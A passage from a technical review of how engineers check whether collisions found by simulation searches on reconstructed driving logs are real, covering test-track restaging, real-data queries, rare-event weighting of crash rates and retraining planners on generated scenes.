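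Before the search, Sorokin and colleagues ran each system ten times on a set of ordinary roads in every simulator and confirmed that it stayed in its lane. *Cam2Sim* shows why this control is needed. Its driving system completed a recorded scenario in all three runs with Gaussian splatting images, but failed every time with plain CARLA graphics. Using plain CARLA as the second simulator for that system might therefore appear to confirm failures that the scenario did not cause.

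A failure can also be false even if it occurs in every simulator. The original TCP network, parts of which were trained in CARLA, failed consistently in all three of Sorokin and colleagues' simulators, so they retrained it on data from each one. Unfamiliar images are a likely cause of the original failures, yet a rule that accepts any failure shared by every simulator would have counted them as valid. A planner trained on real images could fail in several simulators for the same reason.

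Reconstructions of the same log have more errors in common. If the cameras never recorded a car's left side, both Street Gaussians and OmniRe lack that data, and both inherit any mistake in the logged 3D boxes. It is therefore more useful to change the source of the car, as Zhao and colleagues did when they found that complete cars led to far fewer collisions. A failure that occurs with the reconstructed car, a generated car and a library car is unlikely to come from a defect in any of them. It could still come from the street, which all three versions share.

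A failure that doesn't recur isn't necessarily false either, since artifacts in the second simulator may be hiding it.

### Looking for the same situation in real data

In *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation*, Kim, Shenoy and colleagues (2021) proposed looking for simulated failures in recordings of real traffic. An engineer describes the situation in a short program written in Scenic, a language for traffic scenes. For example, the program might specify a car 4 to 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle and outside any junction. An algorithm then checks the labels of each real image one by one. It might first check whether the ego vehicle is on a road, then its heading and the position of the other car, and it rejects the match if any value doesn't fit. It ignores other vehicles in the image. The engineer can then run the perception software on the matching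 images to see whether it makes the same mistake as in simulation.

To test the algorithm, Kim and colleagues took 700 nuScenes images with at most four objects each and asked three people to search them by hand for five situations. The table shows how many images all three people chose.

| Situation | People | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing the ego vehicle's path in a junction | 5 | 7 |
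| Ego vehicle driving against traffic | 0 | 2 |
| Two vehicles in each direction on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Cut-in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had agreed on and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight came from errors in the dataset, such as a label that put a pedestrian in the junction when the image showed them on the pavement. Each search took 7 to 40 minutes.

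This experiment tested only the search for matching images. Kim and colleagues didn't run a perception system on the matches, so the results don't show how many simulated failures also occur with real data.

Dangerous encounters such as cut-ins are rare in logs, so the failures that most need checking are the least likely to have a match. The 2021 method also looks only at single moments, so it can't distinguish a cut-in from a car that is simply at an angle. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to moving traffic. It searches for a stretch of recording in which the starting positions fit and each vehicle then performs the right actions, such as following its lane or changing lanes. An empty result means only that the dataset doesn't contain the scenario, so the failure could still be real.

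If the system also fails on real matches, that is probably the strongest evidence any of these checks can provide that the simulated failure is real. Success is harder to interpret, because the real matches may be easier. For example, a program that accepts any gap from 4 to 10 metres could match a simulated failure at 4 metres to a real gap of 10 metres. There may also be too few matches to reveal the problem, since a system that fails in 30% of such situations still has a 17% chance of getting through five in a row.

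### Retraining the network or leaving out the images

*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) adapts the driving system to rendered images by fine-tuning its perception models, aiming to improve their results on those images while maintaining them on real ones. Ideally, the system would then behave the same way on both.

Retraining can reduce the real-to-sim gap without improving the images. But if a developer retrains only the copy used for testing, the tests no longer apply to the software in the car. The retrained model could also learn to ignore blurred edges, which would help with artifacts but might hurt when spray blurs the outline of a real lorry. It might even learn to use the artifacts, as Goff and colleagues later reported for planners trained in comma.ai's simulator. Retraining is easier to justify if the developer puts the same version in the car, repeats the tests on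 real data, and measures the gap with a renderer that wasn't used in the retraining.

FlowSim works with features instead of images. It takes the features that the driving system computed from a real frame and uses them, along with the actors' positions, the map and the ego vehicle's motion, to predict the features at a later moment. For UniAD, it first shifts the old features to match the ego vehicle's movement, then uses a neural network to estimate what else has changed. UniAD's unmodified planner turns the result into a plan.

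Wu and colleagues trained FlowSim to reproduce features from real images. For moments between 1.5 and 4 seconds after the real frame, UniAD's plans with FlowSim were 0.60 to 0.66 metres from those it made with real images, about the same as with SplatAD. Its detections were much closer to the real ones with FlowSim, with average position errors of about 2 metres instead of 4.65. Each step took 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.13 for SplatAD.

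FlowSim is useful as a second simulator because its errors differ from a renderer's. If a collision also occurs in FlowSim, a hole in the rendered car can't be the only explanation. But all of these accuracy figures come from logged situations, because only those have real features for comparison. For edited traffic, the paper shows one example, in which a car that stopped at a red light in the log keeps driving. FlowSim also has to be retrained for each perception network. Its predicted features look smoother than real ones, so it would probably miss unusual perception failures.

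### Triage of one reported collision

In the earlier cut-in, the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a saloon moves into its lane at 7.5 m/s. Suppose a search returns a case in which an end-to-end planner hits the saloon after 2.2 seconds. The log showed the saloon only from behind. The planner replans every half second, and its network outputs a list of detected objects ten times a second. The results below are invented.

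The engineers first check that the collision was avoidable, and find that braking at 1.8 m/s² from 1.5 seconds would have prevented it. They then repeat the run five times and also try slightly different gaps, and the planner crashes every time. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a reconstruction error, because a hole in the reconstructed saloon car would be present in every run.

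Next, they render the unmodified log. The plans from real and rendered images differ by only 0.2 metres on average, so the planner seems to handle the rendered images.

The network detected the saloon in 14 of 22 frames, which is enough to count as detected under Seyam and colleagues' threshold. But the eight frames in which it missed the saloon all fell between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds, as the saloon turned and showed more of its side. The planner therefore had no detection of the saloon when it made its plan at 1.5 seconds. By the next plan, at 2.0 seconds, it would have needed to brake at 6.3 m/s².

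NeuroNCAP's braking rule would have missed this problem. The saloon comes within 2 metres of the ego vehicle's line after about 1.9 seconds, and by then the network has found it again. If the rule checked every frame, it could still avoid the crash by braking at 4.2 m/s², which would wrongly suggest that the images were fine.

The engineers then give a copy of the planner the true positions. It brakes at 1.5 seconds and avoids the collision. They also rerun the original planner twice with a complete car, once using a generated car and once using one from a library. The network finds the car in every frame of both runs, and neither run ends in a collision. A rendering error now looks likely, although the complete cars might be easier to recognise than a real one.

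Finally, they search real driving data for similar cut-ins and find none, so they search for the view that caused the trouble. In this view, which is common in ordinary overtaking, a car is 6 to 8 metres ahead in the next lane, seen at about 30 degrees from straight behind. They find 12 examples from separate drives, and the network detects the car in all of them. If it missed such cars 30% of the time, the chance of detecting all 12 would be only 1.4%.

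The collision is probably a false failure. Other results would have led the engineers elsewhere:

| Different result | Where to look next |
|---|---|
| The copy also crashes with true positions | The planning part of the network |
| The planner also hits both complete cars | The street, the shadows or the logged 3D boxes, then the planner itself |
| The network also misses real cars from this angle | The perception part, even if the simulated saloon was damaged |

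Before closing the case, the engineers replace the saloon with a complete car and rerun the search. The first search may have selected this path because it exposed the saloon's damaged side, and a different cut-in might reveal a real fault.

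## Whether the failures occur in real driving

If the engineers rerun the search with the complete saloon and the planner's crash passes all their checks, they still won't know whether a real car running the same software would crash, because no real car has been in that situation. Staging the encounter with a real vehicle could settle that. They also won't know how often drivers cut in like this, which only data on ordinary traffic can show.

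### Restaging simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, took failures from a simulator and repeated them with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo 3.5. The researchers drove around a test site in California with LiDAR and cameras, then used the data to build a textured 3D copy of the site for the simulator.

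In the test scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops and walks on. Three numbers define each test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 metres) and how long they stop (1 to 3 seconds). A program drew 1,294 random combinations and simulated each one. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the ego vehicle and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which happened in 2% of the runs.

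The researchers chose seven tests for the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but similar to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. A motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Test | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distance in each track run | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 m (collision), 2.24 m, 4.02 m, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
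| Unsafe 2 | 1.91 m | 2.44 m, 3.24 m, 1.58 m, 2.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 m, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 m, 8.01 m, 14.38 m, 8.05 m, 8.48 m | 0 of 5 |
| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 m, 6.36 m, 5.73 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 m, 8.50 m, 7.85 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 m, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Eight track runs used tests that had been unsafe in simulation, and five of them were also unsafe on the track, compared with one of the other 15 runs. If the simulated and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven would have only about a 1% chance of occurring, though this calculation treats the runs as independent, which repeated runs of one test aren't quite. The simulator was therefore useful for choosing tests. But with so few runs, the data are compatible with anywhere from about 25% to 91% of simulated failures recurring on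 the track.

Only one of the five unsafe runs was a collision. The front of the car is 2.1 metres from its centre and the side is 0.95 metres from it, so a pedestrian 1.58 metres from the centre can be clear of the side, while one 2.06 metres from the centre can be touching the bumper.

In the third marginal test, the simulation was instead safer than the track. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run, which Fremont and colleagues call a very near miss. An engineer who relied on the simulator would have judged this test a pass.

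Repeated runs of the same test also differed greatly, from 3.40 to 14.38 metres in one case. Some of this variation probably arose because the platform couldn't start automatically, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. To allow for this, the researchers took the dummy's actual motion from four track runs and simulated each run five times. The car's real and simulated paths were on average 0.9 to 1.4 metres apart, by a measure that tolerates differences in timing, while repeated simulations were only 0.2 to 0.4 metres apart. The simulated car also turned more sharply, perhaps because the simulator didn't properly model a slight slope.

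Fremont and colleagues traced four of the six unsafe track runs to planning, usually because Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. One came from a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. In the run that ended in a collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. The researchers diagnosed only the track runs, so the simulated car may have failed for other reasons. If so, an engineer could fix the fault found in simulation and leave the one that caused the failure on the track.

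Apollo 3.5 dates from January 2019 and is long outdated, but the general finding has held up. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, reports that failures transfer only partially from simulation to physical vehicles.

The 5-in-8 figure doesn't carry over directly to perturbed driving logs. Fremont and colleagues sampled at random and took both unsafe tests from a cluster of similar failures, whereas AdvSim keeps the worst of 75 attempts, which favours attempts with a large simulator error. Fremont and colleagues also scanned the site thoroughly, so unseen surfaces caused fewer problems in their simulator than in a scene rebuilt from one drive. Both differences suggest that failures from a perturbed log would recur less often. However, better equipment would have reproduced the simulated tests more exactly,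 and more of the failures might have recurred.

Tests like these are slow. Setting up the scenario took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took the other half.

### A model car on an indoor track

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran many more tests by using a 1:16-scale electric car. The car drove around an 11-metre track with no traffic, and a simulator reproduced both the car and the track. Three neural networks, including DAVE-2, steered using camera images. All three could drive 50 laps without leaving the road, both in simulation and in reality.

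The researchers then disturbed the images while the car was driving. Some disturbances were general, such as blur, noise, fog or a change in brightness, and came in five levels of strength. For the adversarial ones, a program calculated a faint pattern that would push a particular network's steering to one side and added it to the images. The researchers scored each test's severity by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early the failure happened.

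| Disturbance | Tests in each setting | Failed in simulation | Failed in reality | Same severity | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 285 | 69% | 72% | 58% | 15% | 27% |
| Adversarial | 36 | 89% | 61% | 56% | 44% | 0% |

For the general disturbances, the simulated and real failure rates are almost the same, but the severity differed in 42% of the individual tests. A simulator can therefore predict the overall failure rate well but often be wrong about particular failures. The real car also failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed.

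The adversarial results are more relevant to a search, because both use a program to find the input that does the most damage to a particular network. The attacks were less severe in reality than in simulation in 16 of the 36 tests, and never more severe. Stocco and colleagues suggest that a simulator's clean images are easier to attack than real ones, which are noisier and more varied. But these attacks altered pixels, and a car that cuts in is still dangerous when the camera image is noisy. The result is therefore only weak evidence that failures found by optimisation may be less severe on the road.

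Stocco and colleagues trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so some of the differences in their comparison may come from the training. The task was to stay in lane on a track with no other road users.

A network's uncertainty could help testers decide which passed tests to repeat with a real vehicle. The researchers estimated uncertainty by running each network many times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much its steering varied. If they had repeated only the passed tests with above-median uncertainty, they would have needed 42 real runs instead of 86 and still found 21 of the 25 failures.

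### Real drives and their reconstructions

Unlike these two studies, *Cam2Sim* used a scene rebuilt from a driving log, and it tested the same trained network in reality and in simulation. A modified Volkswagen Passat drove along a 450-metre residential street in Munich at a fixed 20 km/h, with a DAVE-2 network controlling only the steering. The researchers ran the network three times on the real street, three times with images rendered by Gaussian splatting and three times with the ordinary graphics of the CARLA simulator.

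With the ordinary graphics, the car got only 20% to 23% of the way. It left the road twice and crashed once. None of these failures occurred on the real street, so they were probably false. With the rendered images, the car completed every run, as it did in reality.

However, it drove somewhat differently in the rendered runs. It was outside the driving corridor used for comparison 67.3% of the time, by about half a metre on average, and it steered more smoothly than the real car. These differences hardly matter on an open street, but half a metre can determine whether a car clips a vehicle cutting in.

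The experiment included parked cars but no moving traffic, and the researchers didn't perturb anything. Since the real car never failed, the comparison can't show whether the rendered version would reproduce a real failure. Three successful runs are weak evidence of safety, because a system that failed half the time would complete all three one time in eight.

A larger comparison comes from Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company. In *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025) re-simulated 50 recorded clips in which the company's vehicle either followed another vehicle or dealt with one cutting in. They measured how far the simulated vehicle drifted from the real one's path.

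In the baseline, the planner received the perception results from the real drive, adjusted for the vehicle's new position. In the full test, the simulator rendered camera and LiDAR data for the perception software to process. Both tests used the same simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics, so any difference between their results comes mainly from the rendered data and how the perception software handled it.

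| Situation | Perception input | Sideways drift, median | Sideways drift, 90th percentile | Drift along the road, median | Drift along the road, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Real results | 0.03 m | 0.08 m | 0.70 m | 0.81 m |
| Following | Rendered data | 0.09 m | 0.43 m | 0.85 m | 3.33 m |
| Cut-in | Real results | 0.02 m | 0.04 m | 3.19 m | 3.20 m |
| Cut-in | Rendered data | 0.29 m | 0.99 m | 0.90 m | 5.36 m |

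Zeng and colleagues compare the drift with the length of the drives, which averaged 110 metres for following and 180 metres for cut-ins, and conclude that the drift is small enough to use rendered data. For a collision test, the gap to the other car is a better comparison. In the earlier cut-in example, the bumpers started 5.5 metres apart, and one cut-in clip in ten drifted by almost that much or more.

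In the cut-in baseline, the drift along the road is almost the same at the median and the 90th percentile, which suggests a constant error elsewhere in the simulator, perhaps in the timing or the vehicle dynamics. The median drift was smaller with rendered data, so two errors may have partly cancelled out. A small total drift therefore doesn't prove that each part of the simulator is accurate.

These were real cut-ins recorded by the cameras, so the drift would probably be larger for a cut-in created by a search. Zeng and colleagues also report only distances, so their results don't show how often only one of the two vehicles, simulated or real, would collide.

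### A developer's 99.7% realism score

Waabi, a company that develops self-driving lorries, reports the most impressive figure. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company recreates a real drive in its simulator, runs the same software release in closed loop and compares the lorry's simulated path with the real one. The realism score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{average relative distance}) \times 100$$

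Waabi's simulator scored 99.7%. Urtasun, the company's founder, calls this irrefutable evidence that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving.

Comparing matched drives is a good method. Urtasun points out that two sets of drives can contain the same number of hard stops for different reasons, such as imaginary pedestrians in simulation and pieces of tyre on a real motorway. Stocco and colleagues support this argument with results that show similar failure rates but different individual outcomes.

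The score is hard to interpret because the post doesn't define what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, a lorry that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.5 metres out on average and still score 99.7%. By the same measure, a drift of 5.36 metres over a 180-metre cut-in would score 97%, even though an error that size could easily determine whether the vehicles collide.

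The post also omits the number of tests. Its five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, are ordinary manoeuvres such as taking an exit or changing lanes for merging traffic. Good agreement in these manoeuvres is necessary, but a simulator could achieve it and still be inaccurate in a near-collision, where the vehicle brakes or swerves hard and small differences grow quickly.

### The missing experiment

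No one appears to have published an experiment in which researchers found a failure by perturbing a driving log and then staged the same encounter with a real vehicle. Developers may have done this privately, and the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues can't rule that out because it covers only peer-reviewed studies and excludes industrial reports. It does show that little published evidence bears on collisions. Of the 235 studies, 132 compare simulation with reality directly, and only 34 report any safety outcome, such as collisions or time-to-collision.

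Simulated failures are hard to check in real driving, partly because most logs come from public roads, where nobody can stage a crash. It would be better to record an ordinary drive on a test track, reconstruct it and use the search to find a dangerous cut-in. Researchers could then stage that cut-in on the same track with an inflatable car, along with some cut-ins that the simulated vehicle handled safely. Without these controls, they couldn't tell whether the simulator had predicted the crash correctly or the vehicle simply crashes in every kind of cut-in.

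They would also need to repeat each test. In Fremont and colleagues' study, three of the eight runs of the unsafe tests were safe, so a single run could easily have missed a real fault. The inflatable car would have to start at exactly the right moment, since half a second made the difference between gentle and hard braking in the earlier example.

Mixed reality is a safer intermediate step. Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a real lorry driving on a track while the simulator inserts virtual road users into its live camera and LiDAR data. The lorry's brakes, tyres and computing delays are real, and a collision with a virtual road user damages nothing. But the perturbed actor is still simulated, so a rendering artifact can still cause a false failure. If the lorry avoids the virtual car, the simulated vehicle dynamics or timing may have caused the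 original crash. If the lorry hits it, engineers still have to check whether the lorry would have responded better to a real car.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses mixed reality to separate such causes. It compares more than 311 simulated, mixed-reality and real runs, and measures the differences in driving behaviour, vehicle control and sensor data separately.

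### Why a collision rate from a search is not a crash rate

Even if the real vehicle does crash in the staged encounter, that encounter may never happen in real driving. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) raises this as an open question about test generators in general.

AdvSim's collision rate of 32.0% for the P3 system comes from the worst of 75 attempts in scenes chosen for their potential for conflict. It is therefore closer to the share of difficult scenes in which the search could find a collision than to a measure of danger on the road. The rate would probably rise with 750 attempts, even though P3 would be no more dangerous.

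The 2% of simulations that were unsafe in Fremont and colleagues' study isn't a real-world rate either. Their program didn't search for the worst case, but it drew each of the three numbers evenly from a range. Real pedestrians may hesitate for three seconds much less often than for one, or not hesitate at all.

To get a crash rate, testers need to know how often each scenario occurs. Let $x$ be a scenario, $p(x)$ its probability in real traffic, and $f(x)$ a function that is 1 if the driving system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the average of $f(x)$ over scenarios drawn from $p$. Estimating this average by sampling from $p$ is slow because nearly all the sampled scenarios are harmless.

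Importance sampling gets around this by drawing scenarios from another distribution, $q$, in which dangerous ones are more common, and then correcting for the change:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Each test is weighted by $p/q$. If the testers make a kind of scenario 400 times as common as it is in real traffic, each failure in it counts as 1/400 of a failure.

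### A weighted failure rate in numbers

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated cut-ins and divides them into three groups by the gap to the ego vehicle. Within each group, the cut-ins vary as they do in real traffic. All the numbers are invented.

| Gap | Share in real traffic ($p$) | Share of tests ($q$) | Tests | Failures | Weight ($p/q$) | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 15 m | 98.9% | 20% | 200 | 0 | 4.945 | 0 |
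| 8 to 15 m | 1% | 40% | 400 | 8 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| Under 8 m | 0.1% | 40% | 400 | 160 | 0.0025 | 0.4 |

The system failed in 168 of the 1,000 tests, or 16.8%. The weighted failures add up to 0.6, so the estimated failure rate in real traffic is 0.06% of cut-ins. The raw rate is 280 times this estimate. The developer would need about 106,000 tests to reach the same precision by drawing cut-ins at their natural frequency.

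This is still a rate per cut-in. If the vehicle encounters one cut-in every 50 kilometres, cut-ins would cause a failure about once every 83,000 kilometres. Other kinds of danger would need separate estimates.

The result depends heavily on $p$, which is hardest to measure for the rare encounters that affect the result most. If 0.2% rather than 0.1% of real cut-ins have a gap under 8 metres, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.06% to 0.10%. Logs contain few such encounters, so an error of this size is quite possible. A developer with a large fleet can measure these shares much more accurately than a researcher with a public dataset.

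False failures can distort the estimated crash rate even more. Suppose a rendering artifact causes one collision in a cut-in with a gap of over 15 metres. That failure has a weight of 4.945 and raises the estimate from 0.06% to 0.55%, about nine times the correct figure. A false failure in the most dangerous group would hardly change the estimate. Engineers who want a crash rate should therefore examine failures in ordinary traffic first, even though engineers searching for the worst case give them the least attention.

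### Why a maximising search has no usable sampling distribution

To use the formula, testers must know $q$ for every scenario they run, but AdvSim's search doesn't provide it. Bayesian optimisation picks the most promising perturbation instead of drawing one at random from a known distribution, so there is no probability to divide by. Genetic search makes random changes, but the probability of reaching a particular trajectory depends on all the earlier generations and is practically impossible to calculate.

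A known $q$ would also have to give every possible failure some chance of being drawn, because weighting cannot correct for failures that the search had no chance of finding. A maximising search concentrates on one promising region and may never try another in which the system also fails.

Learned traffic models such as STRIVE help with $p$ but not $q$. These models estimate how likely a behaviour is, so engineers could use them to rank failures and fix the more plausible ones first. But STRIVE's estimates are least reliable for the vehicle that causes the collision, because its training data contain no collisions.

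The total probability of all similar paths that lead to a failure is more useful than the probability of one exact trajectory, which isn't very meaningful. Suppose a model like SaFeR builds a path by choosing ten motions from a vocabulary, each with a probability of 5%. The whole path then has a probability of about 1 in 10 trillion, but an ordinary lane change described in the same detail would also be extremely unlikely.

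A search result can help engineers estimate how often a failure would occur in real driving. They can vary the gap, the speeds and the timing around the failure to find out where it stops happening. For example, if the system fails whenever the gap is between 7 and 9 metres and the other car is 2 to 3 m/s slower, they can count how often such cut-ins occur in real logs. If the system would also fail in these cut-ins on a real road, their frequency gives a minimum failure rate, since the search may have missed other failures.

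### Rare-event methods that keep track of probability

Other researchers have built the weights into the search. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) learned a model of normal motorway traffic from recorded driving and used it as $p$. Their program then shifted $q$ in stages towards more dangerous traffic. It could still calculate the weights because it drew every scenario from a known distribution. The method was 2 to 20 times faster than drawing scenarios from $p$. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied the same idea to OpenPilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software.

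The speed-up is modest compared with what a maximising search such as AdvSim seems to offer, but a rare-event method has to cover all the likely ways of failing well enough to estimate their total probability. AdvSim only returns a bad case for an engineer to study.

In *Intelligent Driving Intelligence Test for Autonomous Vehicles with Naturalistic and Adversarial Environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) let the surrounding cars drive normally most of the time. At selected moments, a car becomes more likely to make a dangerous manoeuvre. The program records how much more likely, so it can weight each crash afterwards to account for the increase.

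Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, improved the choice of moments when other cars drive dangerously. They trained the dangerous cars by trial and error but removed uneventful stretches from the training data, because nearly all driving contains no information about what causes a crash. They also tested a real vehicle on physical tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They report that the method evaluates a driving system 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in normal traffic.

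These results are older, but newer generators still need the correction. The collision rates given earlier for SaFeR and KG-ASG, both from 2026, are unweighted, so they measure how well a generator causes crashes, not how often a vehicle would crash in real driving. Applying the rare-event approach to reconstructed scenes would also require the probability of the scene itself. A log records one street at one moment with one set of surrounding cars, and a developer who picks the most dangerous-looking logs changes the distribution of scenes before the search begins.

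## Training on the generated scenarios

Developers can also train the driving system on perturbed scenes, hoping it will stop failing in them. Most driving networks learn by imitation, which means they are trained to plan what the human driver did in the log. But in a perturbed scene, a car may cut in that the human driver never encountered, so someone has to supply the correct behaviour. Researchers have kept the old human path as the target, planned a new path that avoids the collision, or replaced the target path with rewards for safe driving.

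### Keeping the human path

AdvSim can reuse the human path because its search rejects any perturbation that would cause a collision with that path. Wang and colleagues first trained P3 for 80,000 steps, until it stopped improving, and then for another 10,000 on perturbed scenes. For comparison, they gave a second copy the same amount of extra training on real scenes chosen for their potential for conflict.

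| Extra training for P3 | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, perturbed scenes | Distance from human path after 5 s, perturbed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 32.0% | 6.63 m |
| Hard real scenes | 7.0% | 21.1% | 5.98 m |
| AdvSim scenes | 7.3% | 17.7% | 5.72 m |

Training on AdvSim scenes lowered the collision rate on perturbed scenes by 14.3 percentage points, but training on hard real scenes alone lowered it by 10.9. The generated scenes' advantage is 3.4 points, or about 14 of the 409 test scenes. On the original scenes, the two trained copies differ by about one collision. A developer with plenty of difficult logs might get most of the benefit from those logs alone.

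The fall to 17.7% probably also overstates how much safer P3 became. Wang and colleagues appear to have generated the test scenes before retraining P3, so they targeted the old version's weaknesses. Scenes the search found on other systems make a fairer test. PLT, the modular system, went through the same kind of retraining.

| Scenes found on | P3, before | P3, after | PLT, before | PLT, after |
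|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL | 6.8% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 7.3% |
| NMP | 14.0% | 11.6% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| PLT | 13.1% | 10.8% | 31.6% | 14.3% |
| P3 | 32.0% | 17.7% | 22.2% | 15.1% |

P3's collision rate fell by 45% on its own scenes but only by about a fifth on the other systems' scenes. Wang and colleagues don't report a new search against the retrained P3, which would have shown how many failures were still easy to find.

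The human path also limits what a network can learn. In most AdvSim scenes, that path is ordinary driving that happens to miss the perturbed actor, so the network learns to continue past a threatening vehicle and gets few examples of emergency braking. This helps if the planner overreacts. In the earlier example with the reversing bus, the retrained P3 avoided the rear-end collision by passing the bus smoothly and returning to its lane. But if the human was already slowing for a junction before a cut-in began, the network learns to brake before it has a reason to.

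### Planning an escape as the target

P3 is now outdated, and CriticalScenes trains newer planners on its planned escapes instead of the recorded path.

Theocharous and colleagues try to keep badly rendered cars out of the training data by choosing the perturbed actor according to how well the log covers it. For each reconstructed car, the program records which of eight directions the cameras saw it from and compares them with the directions from which the new encounter would show it. It discards cars with too little coverage and ranks the rest by how well the viewpoints and distances match. This would exclude the saloon with the missing side from the earlier example. As a result, the training set also consists mostly of encounters that the log can show well, which aren't necessarily the ones most useful for training a planner.

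Reconstructing a street takes about an hour, and each additional scenario on that street takes less than 3 minutes. The average was 19.5 minutes per scenario for the 188 accepted scenarios from 53 streets. The researchers mixed 100 of these scenarios with 100 real nuScenes scenes for training and kept 20 from other streets for an open-loop test. They froze the perception parts of UniAD and SparseDrive, so training changed only prediction and planning.

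They then ran both planners on NeuroNCAP. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Planner | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 33.1% | 90.2% | 76.8% | 66.7% |
| UniAD, trained | 23.1% | 94.0% | 78.4% | 65.2% |
| SparseDrive, original | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive, new anchors only | 61.0% | 74.0% | 36.0% | 57.0% |
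| SparseDrive, new anchors and trained | 19.7% | 50.6% | 14.4% | 28.2% |

UniAD hardly improved in closed-loop driving, although its open-loop results looked much better. On the 20 held-out scenarios, the distance between its plan and the escape path after three seconds fell from 16.77 to 1.99 metres, and its collision rate at that point fell from 9.64% to 3.63%.

Before training, UniAD's plans in the generated scenes were already 7.18 metres off after one second, compared with 0.84 metres on ordinary nuScenes recordings. A missed evasive manoeuvre can't account for such a large error, since even braking at 8 m/s² changes a car's position by only 4 metres in the first second. UniAD was probably misjudging its own speed or position, and much of the open-loop gain may have come from correcting that.

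SparseDrive's plans, by contrast, moved further from the escape paths, from 1.97 to 2.39 metres, yet it collided less often in both tests. There is usually more than one way to avoid a car, so a plan can be safe without matching the path that Hybrid A\* found.

### What the anchor test does and doesn't separate

SparseDrive builds its plans from 18 fixed template paths, called anchors, with six for each instruction (turn left, go straight or turn right). None of these was designed for emergencies. Theocharous and colleagues took the part of each escape path where the ego vehicle was furthest to the side, grouped these parts into three clusters per instruction, and added the average of each cluster as a new anchor, bringing the total to 27.

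Without further training, the extra anchors raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%. Training on the generated scenes then cut the rate to 28.2%. The researchers conclude that these scenes, rather than the extra anchors alone, caused the improvement.

That goes a little too far. A network that has never learned when to use an anchor will probably use it badly, so the 57.0% is a weak baseline. The experiment doesn't include a version with 27 anchors trained only on the 100 real scenes, or one with the original 18 anchors trained on the generated scenes. Without these, it's unclear how much of the gain came from the dangerous scenes and how much their benefit depends on the new anchors. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that UniAD improved less because it had no such anchors, but present this as an untested hypothesis.

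The choice of checkpoint (the saved version of the network) is also a concern. SparseDrive did best in closed loop after the second of five passes through the training data and then got worse, so the researchers report the second version. They don't mention using a separate set of scenes to choose it. If they used NeuroNCAP itself, the 28.2% makes the result look slightly better than it is, although picking the best of five versions is unlikely to explain a fall of 24.5 points.

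The starting point raises a bigger doubt. Seyam and colleagues report 28.0% for SparseDrive before any such training, which is almost exactly what Theocharous and colleagues reached after it. If Theocharous and colleagues' planner started from 52.7% because of a difference in settings, the same training might achieve much less on a well-configured SparseDrive.

### Improvement with a different renderer

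CriticalScenes renders its training images with Street Gaussians and repairs them with Fixer, whereas NeuroNCAP uses NeuRAD. A planner that had learned only to react to a quirk of Street Gaussians shouldn't do better on NeuroNCAP. SparseDrive's improvement is therefore good evidence against that kind of overfitting.

The planner could still learn a more general shortcut, which is to take evasive action whenever the images look rendered. In the training mix, the real images show ordinary driving and the rendered ones always show danger. The shortcut would also work on NeuroNCAP, because every image there is rendered and every run contains a threat, but it would be useless on a real road. Freezing the perception parts makes the shortcut harder to learn but not impossible, since the features they pass to the planner may still carry traces of the rendering.

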